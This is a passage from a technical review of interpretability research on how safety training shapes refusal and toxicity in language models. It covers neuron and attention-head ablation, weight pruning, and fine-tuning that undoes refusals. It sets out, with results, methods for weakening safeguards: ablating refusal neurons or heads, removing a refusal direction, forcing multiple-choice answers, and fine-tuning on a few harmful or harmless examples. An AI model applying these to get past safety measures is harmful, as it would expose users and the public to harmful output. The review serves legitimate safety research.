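The four groups together match the effect of DPO, but this is less surprising because they contain every neuron that lowers toxicity and none that raises it. The last column of the first table is more informative. It shows that copying only the toxicity-raising changes into the original models made all four more toxic. Gemma and Mistral did not become noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so general damage is unlikely to explain the increase. GPT-2 Medium did become much worse, so its score of 0.853 is less reliable. DPO therefore made changes that affect toxicity in both directions, and these partly offset each other to produce the net reduction.

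However, this opposition could have arisen by chance. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between how much a neuron's activation changed and how closely its output vector aligned with the toxicity probe, and they describe the changes as largely random. Random changes would raise the toxic contribution of about half the neurons and lower that of the other half, which is close to the observed split. The small excess on one side still needs explaining, and it suggests that DPO shifts the balance among many small contributions.

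### Fifty neurons and the refusal gap

*Perturbation Probing* (April 2026) applies signed scores to refusal itself. The method compares the model's activations on a harmful prompt $x$ with those on a slightly altered version $\tilde x$ that disrupts its recognition of harmful words. Each feed-forward neuron $n$ then gets the score

$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n, \qquad c_n = d\cdot v_n, \qquad \Delta a_n = a_n(\tilde x) - a_n(x)$$

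The vector $d$ is the average vocabulary vector of the refusal-opening tokens minus that of the compliance-opening tokens. The coupling $c_n$ is positive if the neuron's output vector $v_n$ points toward refusing and negative if it points toward complying. $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation. The product $c_n \Delta a_n$ estimates how much the neuron's direct contribution to the refusal gap changes when the alteration makes the harm harder for the model to recognize. A neuron scores high only if it responds to the alteration and affects the opening words.

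In Qwen3-4B, the researchers selected the 50 highest-scoring of 350,208 neurons. Nearly all lie in the last fifth of the network. Ablating them reduced the refusal gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 other prompts, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The researchers also copied the selected neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless ones, and the model refused all six.

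The output vectors of 22 of these neurons point toward refusing, and those of the other 28 point toward complying. But a neuron that points toward complying favors refusal if its activation is negative, which is presumably how the 28 neurons suppress compliance. Ablating both groups together reduced the gap by roughly the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if they push the same way. Both groups therefore suppress compliance and do not cancel each other, although *Perturbation Probing* calls this a push-pull architecture. They are supposed to oppose a tendency to comply that the model acquired in pretraining, but the researchers did not identify the components responsible for that tendency.

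Their comparison with the base model makes this tendency harder to establish. They report a refusal gap of about +4 in the base model and about +16 after alignment. A strong push from pretraining toward complying at the first token should have made the base gap negative. The positive gap may reflect some reluctance learned from text. It may also come from the choice of tokens, since the refusal-opening tokens include "I", which begins many sentences that aren't refusals. In either case, alignment seems to have strengthened an existing preference for those tokens instead of reversing a preference for compliance.

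The researchers also compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after alignment. Every change above their detection threshold was in the attention layers, and none of the 50 neurons identified in that model overlapped with the changed weights. The researchers conclude that training altered attention so that it sends a safety signal through existing feed-forward neurons. The lack of overlap is not separate evidence for this, because feed-forward neurons cannot overlap with attention weights. Changes below the threshold could also matter, as they evidently did for toxicity. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that safety training created a given suppressing neuron.

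### Changed wording and harmful answers

Despite the 64% fall in the gap, Qwen3-4B still rarely complied with harmful requests. When the researchers ablated the 50 neurons and gave the model 520 such requests, the format of the response changed on 80% of them. On 296 requests (57%), the model replaced a standard refusal with a statement that the requested act was illegal or unethical. Another 96 responses (18%) were ambiguous, and some began with a title or the opening of a story. The model complied with only three requests, and included disclaimers each time. On seven requests about suicide, the refusal became firmer, so some of the 50 neurons may normally soften the wording.

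In the same study, the researchers also report that this ablation turned 12 of 14 refusals (86%) into compliance on the prompts used to find the neurons. That result seems hard to reconcile with three out of 520.

The two results probably differ because the tests define compliance differently. The larger test has a separate category for warnings that do not help the user, while the smaller one only distinguishes refusing from complying, on responses cut off after 60 tokens. If the larger test also counted warnings and ambiguous responses as compliance, its total would be 395 of 520, or 76%, which is close to the smaller test's 12 of 14. The smaller test also used prompts on which the neurons were already known to matter. Its result is therefore weak evidence that the ablated model gave harmful answers.

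After the ablation, refusal openings still scored higher than compliance openings on average, and the size of this gap is consistent with the modest effect on harmful answers. The 50 neurons were therefore only part of the suppressing side, and they mainly determined how the model declined.

Other models depend less on neurons of this kind. Ablating 50 selected neurons reduced the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers suggest that Gemma-2's feed-forward neurons carry a safety signal in earlier layers, but that attention neutralizes it before it reaches the output. Gemma models also apply an extra normalization after each layer's output, which makes the simple coupling $c_n$ inaccurate, so the method may have selected the wrong neurons.

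The researchers explain these differences with a ratio, dividing the last feed-forward layer's contribution to the gap by the contribution already in the residual stream. Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81% of the variation in how much ablation reduced the gap. But it predicts the effect on any one model only roughly. Llama-3.2-3B had a ratio of 0.62 and Gemma-3-4B had one of 0.20, yet ablation reduced the gap equally in both.

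### Attention heads that work against refusal

Attention may also determine whether a refusal signal persists on harmless prompts. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare each component's output at the last token with the refusal direction. Feed-forward layers generally write toward refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Several attention heads write toward refusal only on harmful prompts, and on harmless ones their similarity to the refusal direction shifts toward zero or becomes negative. An ordinary helpful answer may therefore involve some cancellation, with attention offsetting the feed-forward layers' push toward refusal. Cosine similarity ignores the size of each output, so the comparison can't show how much of that push is offset.

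*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* examines a case in which the push against refusal outweighs the push toward it when it should not. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the final layer's activations, then tracked its score through the chain of thought of several reasoning models. In models that often answered harmful requests, the score rose to a high plateau during the reasoning and fell sharply at the last few tokens, just before the response began. Well-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop.

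The last tokens of the reasoning are a fixed closing sequence, so whatever causes the drop has to bring information from earlier in the text. Attention heads do this. The researchers took the vector $o_h$ that each head $h$ adds to the residual stream at these tokens and scored it with the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$:

$$s_h = w\cdot o_h + b$$

The few heads that push strongly against refusal, which the researchers call refusal suppression heads, lie in the later layers. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 originally answered 19% to 38% of harmful requests, and ablating 3% of the heads brought these attack success rates below 10%. In a separate test, ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score.

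The attack success rate may have fallen because the models refused more often, or because the ablation damaged their ability to write a harmful answer. The researchers rescaled the heads' outputs to keep text generation stable, and they warn that removing many heads can make it collapse. The higher refusal score only partly supports the explanation that the models refused more often, because the probe, like the refusal direction, may respond to harm as well as to refusal.

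If the probe does track refusal, components for and against refusal are active at the same token, and removing those against it lets refusal prevail, as cancellation predicts. But the evidence comes from responses in which the model complied, so it shows that an opposing signal can outweigh a refusal signal, not whether successful refusals in well-aligned models also have to overcome such heads.

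A multiple-choice format can have a similar effect on an otherwise well-aligned model. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The models refused some of the questions when they were open-ended, but almost never refused when the same questions came with four options and an instruction to reply with a letter. In the multiple-choice format, they were about as accurate on the questions they had previously refused as on those they hadn't.

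Epifantsev and colleagues then looked for the attention heads in Llama that contribute most to the scores of the four answer letters. They ablated the top ten on questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I", which begins nearly all of the model's refusals, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The result did not replicate in Qwen3-8B, where the correct letter stayed probable after the ablation and the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero.

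The researchers read the Llama result as evidence that selecting an answer competes with refusing, but the two may compete only in the sense that all tokens compete for probability. Suppose the four letters start with about 98% of the probability, and removing the heads lowers each letter's score by about 2.1 while leaving all other scores unchanged. The probability of the correct letter then falls to about 0.67 and that of "I" rises to about 0.05, close to the measured values. The heads could therefore be raising the letters' scores without affecting the refusal signal.

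Their position also makes these heads an unlikely cause of the missing refusal. They lie in roughly the last quarter of Llama's 32 layers, but the two formats already differ at layer 11. There, activations for questions the model usually refuses had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of about 0.11 in the open-ended format and 0.035 in the multiple-choice format, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Something earlier in the network kept the refusal signal weak. This looks more like gating, except that refusal is gated instead of the harmful answer.

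### Opposition in ordinary tasks

Finding components that push in opposite directions is much less impressive if researchers find them in every task they examine. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, searched for supporting and opposing neurons in four ordinary language tasks that don't involve refusing: recognizing names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions.

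Their method, NeuronLLM, scores a neuron by adding up gradients as its activation increases in steps from zero to its actual value, instead of relying on a single straight-line estimate. The gradients are of the probability of the correct answer relative to three wrong ones. The researchers selected neurons using five examples of each task and tested them on 100 others. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, averaged over the four tasks, when the researchers set neurons' activations to zero or doubled them.

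| Model | Supporting neurons set to zero | Opposing neurons doubled | Supporting neurons doubled | Opposing neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −42.1% | −44.6% | +14.3% | +10.8% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −46.0% | −28.9% | +19.3% | +19.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | −22.8% | −26.0% | +7.9% | +3.7% |

In all three models, setting the opposing neurons to zero improved accuracy on tasks that nobody had trained the model to avoid. The same neuron could also help with one task and interfere with another. A neuron that lowers the refusal score may therefore do so only as a side effect of some unrelated function.

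Some opposition is almost mathematically inevitable. Suppose each of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B contributed an independent random amount to some score, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The positive and negative contributions would each add up to about 270 times the typical size of the net result. Real contributions are neither independent nor random, but Oskin also found large opposing totals on ordinary text. A count of positive and negative contributions is therefore weak evidence that safety training set one group of components against another.

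The sign of a contribution also depends on the direction a researcher chooses. Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 Medium into three perpendicular directions, corresponding roughly to obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of the neurons they examined pointed toward at least one of these directions and away from at least one other, so most of these neurons could be labeled "toxic" or "anti-toxic" depending on the direction used. If each neuron's three signs were random and independent, the expected figure would be 75%.

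*Perturbation Probing* contains some evidence against this objection. The researchers applied their method to six ordinary behaviors, including recalling facts, choosing a language and writing code. For each behavior, they found 50 high-scoring neurons, but ablating them had no effect in Qwen3-4B. They conclude that their method finds influential neurons only where training opposed a tendency from pretraining and the opposition is concentrated in the feed-forward layers, as with refusal and resistance to users' false beliefs.

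The null results show that a high score does not guarantee an effect, which makes the large effect on refusal more meaningful. They do not establish that opposition is specific to safety training, because Li and colleagues, using a different method, found influential neurons pushing in both directions on four ordinary tasks. If safety training created the opposition, the suppressing contribution should be larger in the aligned model than in the base model, while the promoting contribution should be about the same.

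### Evidence for cancellation in the strict sense

Llama-3.1-8B after DPO probably meets the strict definition of cancellation for toxicity. Its neurons' activations shifted by only 0.66% on average, so most neurons that promoted toxicity before training must still promote it almost as strongly. But neurons that suppress toxicity were already active in the original model, which still produced toxic text. DPO adjusted an existing balance between the two groups, and calling the result cancellation leaves out the dampening that also occurred.

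For refusal, the best evidence comes from a check that *Perturbation Probing* uses to validate its scores. Write the refusal gap as $B + R$, where $B$ is the contribution of the neurons to be removed and $R$ is the contribution of everything else. After the removal, $R$ may take a new value $R'$, so the gap changes by

$$-B + (R' - R)$$

If the removed neurons had been keeping some promoting components inactive, removing them would activate those components. $R'$ would be much lower than $R$, and the gap would fall by more than $B$. If the promoting components had already been active, $R'$ would be about equal to $R$, and the gap would fall by almost exactly $B$. The researchers computed $B$ from the neurons' activations in the intact model and compared it with the measured fall in the gap. They used the final residual stream's projection onto $d$ so that the contributions add up exactly.

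| Neurons removed | Measured fall divided by $B$, Qwen3-4B | Measured fall divided by $B$, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.37 |

In Qwen3-4B, the removed neurons' own contributions account for nearly all of the change. With 1,000 neurons removed, the refusal gap became negative on average, so the remaining components favored complying. Their total contribution had changed little, so much of that push toward compliance was probably present but canceled while the model was refusing, at least for the opening words of a response. The evidence for cancellation is weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, where the rest of the network shifted further toward compliance when the neurons were removed, as it would if some promoting components had been partly gated. About half of Llama's responses had also degraded with 1,000 neurons removed.

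The size of the promoting contribution in the Qwen result remains uncertain because the researchers measured the sign of the refusal gap after the final normalization but tested the prediction before it. $R$ could also stay almost unchanged if a gate opened but backup components took over. Because the selected neurons act late in the network, removing them would not open a gate in an earlier layer. Such a gate could keep the components that supply the content of a harmful answer inactive even while others favor a compliant start to the response.

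## Whether the harmful capability stays intact

Whether the harmful capability survives safety training depends on what counts as the capability. For example, a model could favor a compliant opening but have nothing useful to write after it. A model might know the relevant facts, recognize that a request is harmful, explain why it is harmful, or write an answer that someone could use. Researchers can damage one of these abilities and leave another almost unchanged, so evidence that one is intact does not show that the others are.

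### Facts behind a refusal

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, looked for knowledge that models withhold when they refuse to answer questions about values. They put 864 survey questions to 26 models and compared the answers with those of people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused, the researchers took its scores for the permitted answers at the first position of its response and rescaled them into probabilities. On 29 sensitive questions, these withheld answers scored 0.718 for closeness to the human average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely.

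The two scores come from different questions, because the models refused some and answered others, and the gap between the averages did not hold up on a broader set of 222 questions. But withheld answers only need to be about as good as expressed ones to show that the knowledge survived. Results from successive training stages also suggest that it did. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning, while the accuracy of the answers it did give went from 0.599 to 0.670 to 0.667.

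When the model refused in this experiment, the output of the components that compute the answer was still readable in the final scores. Cancellation or dampening fits this result better than the gate that Zahraei and colleagues describe, because a gate in the strict sense would leave those components inactive. The result doesn't distinguish cancellation from dampening, because the rescaling discards how strongly the model supports the permitted answers as a group.

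Opinions about family and religion are very different from hazardous knowledge. The multiple-choice experiment by Epifantsev and colleagues is more relevant because it used hazardous questions, and both models were about as accurate on those they normally refused as on the others. Of the four meanings of "intact", retained factual knowledge has the most support.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

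A model needs more than factual knowledge to write a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues tried to find the weights that this ability depends on in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They zeroed the weights whose signed scores most favored harmful responses, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the Llama model's 8 billion.

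StrongREJECT, the classifier used to grade responses, gives a score from 0 to 1 for both willingness to comply and specific, relevant information. A response that neither refuses nor helps scores low. This avoids the main weakness of keyword judges, which count any response without a refusal phrase as compliant.

A lower score could just mean that the model refuses more, so Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal and prefilled a compliant opening. Under these conditions, removing the weights lowered the Llama model's score from 0.67 to 0.35 on harmful requests from a dataset that the researchers had not used to find the weights. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14 billion parameters) and 0.46 (32 billion). Scores fell further, by 82% to 95%, on requests from the dataset used to find the weights and decide how many to remove. Scores on a trivia test fell by no more than five percentage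 points. The weights clearly matter for harmful answers in general, but two of the three models kept much of their ability to answer harmful requests from the other dataset.

The pruned models refused even after a compliant opening if they still could. With refusal disabled, they often produced incoherent or repetitive text.

Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Like other random controls, this is a weak test. In a harder test, Orgad and colleagues kept the top-ranked weights and removed the same number from just below them in the ranking. This made harmful answers less common, but by less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in both Qwen models.

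A third control removed the weights that most support correct answers to trivia questions. Trivia accuracy and harmful answers then declined roughly in proportion. Harmful answers depend on factual recall, so damaging recall also reduces them. Factual recall, however, doesn't depend on most of the weights specific to harmful answers.

The researchers also identified weights from one category of harm, such as malware, after discarding every example that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Removing those weights substantially reduced harmful answers in almost every other category, including hate speech and physical harm. Malware and hate speech draw on few of the same facts, so the shared weights probably do not store facts. They more likely support something every harmful answer requires, such as continuing a response the model has learned to avoid.

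Scores on most general benchmarks changed little, but instruction following dropped noticeably, partly because the pruned models refused too much. The Llama model refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The Qwen models still answered about 90% of these questions at length but often apologized first. So some of the removed weights must normally inhibit refusal.

This result does not clearly favor cancellation over gating. Cancellation predicts firmer refusals when pruning removes promoting components, but the intact models had been answering the financial questions, and under both accounts promoting components are active while a model answers. A better test would measure the refusal gap before and after pruning on requests the intact model already refuses.

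### Alignment and the promoting side

If safety training only added suppression, the parameters that promote harmful answers should look much the same before and after it. Orgad and colleagues tested this by removing different numbers of weights from base and aligned models and comparing the fall in harmful answers with the loss of trivia accuracy. When harmful answers depend on a small, distinct set of weights, removing those weights can sharply reduce harmful answers with little loss of trivia accuracy. The researchers call such answers separable from the model's other abilities.

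The table shows the largest drop in harmfulness when trivia accuracy fell by at most ten percentage points. The researchers prefilled every model's responses, but disabled refusal only in the models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Fall with refusal working | Fall with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 18.3% | Not tested |
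| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.4% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, first stage of pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, end of pretraining | 77.6% | Not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

With refusal disabled, the fall for OLMo-3 is only 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning but 94.1% after DPO, and reinforcement learning adds almost nothing. OLMo-3 seems to become separable more gradually when refusal is working, but much of the apparent separability after supervised fine-tuning comes from the pruned model refusing more often. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembles OLMo-3 before DPO.

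Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training first installs a refusal mechanism and then concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in a small set of critical weights. They call this concentration mechanistic compression. More than any other result, this one complicates the idea that alignment adds a suppressor and leaves the harmful capability untouched, because it implies that alignment also changes the parameters that promote harmful answers. It is consistent with the finding that DPO barely moves most weights, since many small changes can add up.

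The Qwen models fit the pattern less neatly. Harmfulness could fall by 97.2% in the 14-billion-parameter base model and by 96.3% in its aligned counterpart while refusal still worked, so alignment made no visible difference. The researchers note that Qwen's base models already refuse or caution in 40% to 48% of their responses, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of alignment. That can't fully explain the result, because an intermediate OLMo-3 checkpoint refused or cautioned in 45% of responses and was much less separable.

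This result could also occur without any change in the promoting weights. Suppose that removing a set of weights lowers the promoting contribution from +5 to +3 in both the base and the aligned model. The base model still answers because nothing opposes this contribution. If disabling refusal in the aligned model leaves a suppressing contribution of −4, its score drops from +1 to −1 and it stops answering. The removed weights contribute the same amount in both models, but the aligned model appears far more dependent on them. Some suppression probably did remain after refusal was disabled, because some of the incoherent responses that Orgad and colleagues published are garbled fragments of refusals.

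OLMo-3 shows no outward sign of the stronger leftover suppression that this explanation assumes. With refusal disabled but no weights pruned, it gave harmful answers about as readily after DPO (0.64) as after supervised fine-tuning (0.60). Measuring what the same weights contribute before and after alignment would help decide between the two explanations. For now, a change in the parameters that promote harmful answers seems more likely than not, although the clearest evidence of when it happens comes from one sequence of checkpoints.

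The compressed weights are few but spread across the layers. Removing refusal weights from a consecutive 11% to 16% of the layers had the same effect as removing them everywhere. Removing the weights for harmful answers from any consecutive quarter of the layers did not match the effect of removing them everywhere in any of the three models, and in the Qwen models even half the layers was not enough. Separability grew with model size. Qwen2.5 showed none at 1.5 billion parameters, some at 7 billion but with a significant loss of general ability, and the most at 14 and 32 billion.

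An earlier version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* also used compression to explain why training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave broadly, but the latest version treats compression and this broad misbehavior as distinct phenomena.

### Recognizing and explaining harm

Orgad and colleagues also asked their models whether requests were harmful and why. Pruning had made the models so cautious that they refused these questions too. Llama refused every request for an explanation, and Qwen refused 99% of them. The researchers therefore prefilled the start of the response with suitable text and scored the model's continuation.

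For comparison, they instead removed the weights that suppress harmful answers. Refusals of harmful requests then fell from 85% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 4% in Qwen, so these models needed no prefilling. The table compares the intact models with both altered versions.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Answer-promoting weights removed | Answer-suppressing weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
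| | Harmful requests labeled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | Harmless requests labeled harmless | 98% | 68% | 61% |
| | Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| | Trivia accuracy | 68% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| | Harmful requests labeled harmful | 99% | 90% | 63% |
| | Harmless requests labeled harmless | 100% | 88% | 100% |
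| | Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| | Trivia accuracy | 69% | 65% | 69% |

Removing the promoting weights impairs recognition and explanation far less than it impairs harmful answering. But Llama began to call about a third of harmless requests harmful, and the quality of Qwen's explanations fell by more than a point.

Removing one set of weights impairs harmful answers and spares refusal, while removing the other does the reverse. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as strong evidence that two abilities rely on different parts of the brain. The evidence is weaker here because the researchers selected the weights by ranking them on their predicted effect on harmful answers. The two sets come from opposite ends of that ranking, so they cannot overlap, and one would expect removing them to have opposite effects.

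Orgad and colleagues found further evidence for the dissociation when they repeated the test with the method of Wei and colleagues, which selects weights using the text of refusals. This method removed about 2,600 times as many weights, with almost no overlap with the smaller suppressing set in Llama. It also eliminated most refusals and left the models able to write harmful answers.

The ability to explain harm seems to depend partly on the weights that support refusal. In both models, removing the suppressing weights damaged explanations more than removing the promoting ones did. After the larger removal, Qwen wrote fluent explanations that attributed the harm to irrelevant features of a request, such as its spelling or the cost of carrying it out.

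The ability to recognize harm is harder to isolate. When the researchers removed weights that support judgments of harmfulness in Qwen, the model answered "no" almost every time it was asked whether a request was harmful. But it still refused 81% of harmful requests, so it had probably lost the ability to answer "yes" rather than the ability to recognize harm. In Llama, the researchers could not impair these judgments without also making the model's trivia answers less accurate and its text less coherent.

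These results agree with the earlier finding that activations in base models already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) argues that such a signal can mix a judgment of the request with the model's plan for its reply, so it is not clean evidence of recognition. Qwen's continued refusals are useful evidence because they do not depend on reading its activations.

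### Traces of earlier harmful training

Two models can refuse harmful requests equally often and still differ internally. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave both models in each pair the same safety training, but first trained one of them to comply with 1,000 harmful requests. After safety training, both kinds of model had an average attack success rate below 0.5% on a test of 320 harmful requests.

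The researchers then translated the models' intermediate states into words while the models were responding:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and the matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a change at that layer carries through to the end of the network. The normalization and $W_U$ are the network's usual last step, which gives each token a score. The researchers took the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each of four positions in the response. Another language model judged whether each token named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one, without knowing which history the token came from.

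The models with a harmful history had 0.07, 0.11 and 0.07 more such tokens per list, in order of size, averaged over three training runs and the middle and later layers. That is about one extra token in every 9 to 15 lists. The difference was not consistent across hazards, and in the largest model it reversed for computer crime and for hate and harassment. It also depends on using the matrix $J_\ell$ for the translation. In the one training run the researchers tested without the matrix, the difference vanished in the smallest model and shrank by more than half in the other two.

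After the same small amount of new harmful training, models that had been trained this way before also answered more harmful requests (25%, 45% and 47%) than models that had not (19%, 33% and 43%). With more training, the gap closed in the 4-billion-parameter model.

Safety training evidently left traces of what these models had learned earlier. But the researchers had deliberately taught them this material, and they tested only one fairly old model family, so the result is weak evidence about how much ordinary aligned models retain. The tokens are also ambiguous. While refusing one request, a model had "phishing" among its high-scoring tokens, which could reflect a plan for helping or an understanding of what it was refusing. The judge saw only the request and the token, so it could not tell which. The researchers also did not intervene on these representations to test whether they affect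 later behavior.

### Getting a usable answer

When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on a small number of harmful examples, the models' StrongREJECT scores rose much of the way back to their levels before pruning. So few examples could not have taught the models the facts needed to answer requests on many different topics, which is good evidence that the models still had this knowledge after pruning.

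The pruned models' answers were often less useful to a malicious user than their scores suggested. The researchers had a second model rate how much each response would help such a user, beyond what the prefilled opening already supplied. Intact models that had received the same harmful training had a median rating of 9 out of 10, while many more responses from the pruned models were rated between 1 and 4. These responses kept the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but became vague or stopped where the details should have been, and a few condemned what the user had asked them to praise. StrongREJECT often scored them nearly as high as answers that were actually useful. Because the pruned models recovered the form of a harmful answer more reliably than its content, a recovered attack success rate can overstate how much of the capability has returned.

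A model that stops refusing has not necessarily become more capable. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured what else changes when an intervention weakens refusal. Their main experiment tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 60 prompts: 30 legitimate defensive security tasks, 20 general tasks and 10 misuse requests. Unsafe compliance is the share of responses to the misuse requests in which the model did not refuse and used procedural language.

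| Intervention | Security tasks refused | Security score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 11% | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 11% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction made the models much more willing to comply with misuse requests but hardly better at legitimate security work. It reduced refusals of that work no more than removing a random direction did. In a pilot with fewer prompts, it lowered the security scores of all three models. The rise in unsafe compliance, from 3 to about 14 of 30 responses, is based on only ten requests per model, and the measure does not show whether those responses would have worked.

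Most of the jump to 0.87 after fine-tuning must have come from learning the tasks, or at least the kind of answer that scores well, rather than from revealing a hidden capability. The intact models refused only 17% of the security tasks. If those tasks all scored zero, the remaining 83% averaged about 0.55, and ending the refusals should have raised the overall score only to about that level, assuming the refused tasks were no easier than the rest. The same caution applies whenever fine-tuning seems to restore a suppressed ability.

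More capable models may lose less of their ability when a jailbreak gets past their refusals. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that jailbreaks made answers less useful in models trained to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used harmless science questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They measured an average loss of 33.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% in the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

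Factual knowledge can therefore fairly be called intact, as can the ability to recognize harm, with some reservations. The ability to explain harm also survives in aligned models, but it partly depends on the weights that support refusal, so a model that loses its safeguards can lose some of this ability too. Aligned models can still write usable harmful answers, but alignment seems to change which weights this ability depends on, so it is probably not exactly the same as it was after pretraining.

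## Why further training undoes refusals

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples, which can undo refusals even when none of the examples is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested models on 330 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst of five scores. Training on ten harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2-7B-chat. With 100 harmful examples, the rates were 91.8% and 80.0%.

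Harmless data had a smaller effect. After training on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. The models consistently lost more protection against some categories of harm than others, which may mean that the original safety data covered those categories less well.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated the test on newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with only 100 Alpaca examples. They also gave some copies of each model extra safety training beforehand. In one condition they trained all the weights, and in another they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

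| Model | Extra safety examples | Attack success before | After, all weights trained | After, LoRA | MMLU before and after, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6%, 55.0% |
| | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5%, 52.5% |
| | About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1%, 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3%, 69.7% |
| | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0%, 70.9% |
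| | About 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7%, 68.7% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are far more fragile than general ability. The Qwen results support this better than the Llama results. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the original Llama model lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing, while Qwen lost about 9%. An attack success rate can also jump after a small change inside the model, because a small change is enough to reverse a refusal when the model was only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply.

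The fragility also depends on how the developer trains. With LoRA, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples left the original models' refusals intact, but fine-tuning on 5,000 raised attack success to 44.8% in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning also weakens safety in models that process audio.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that proposed explanations focus on either the model or the training data. Most do not require a separate set of suppressing components, so the loss of refusals is not in itself evidence for cancellation.

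### A removable wrapper

One explanation is that safety training adds a small, easily disturbed transformation on top of abilities it leaves unchanged. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this a wrapper in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They studied it in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where they knew exactly which abilities each model had.

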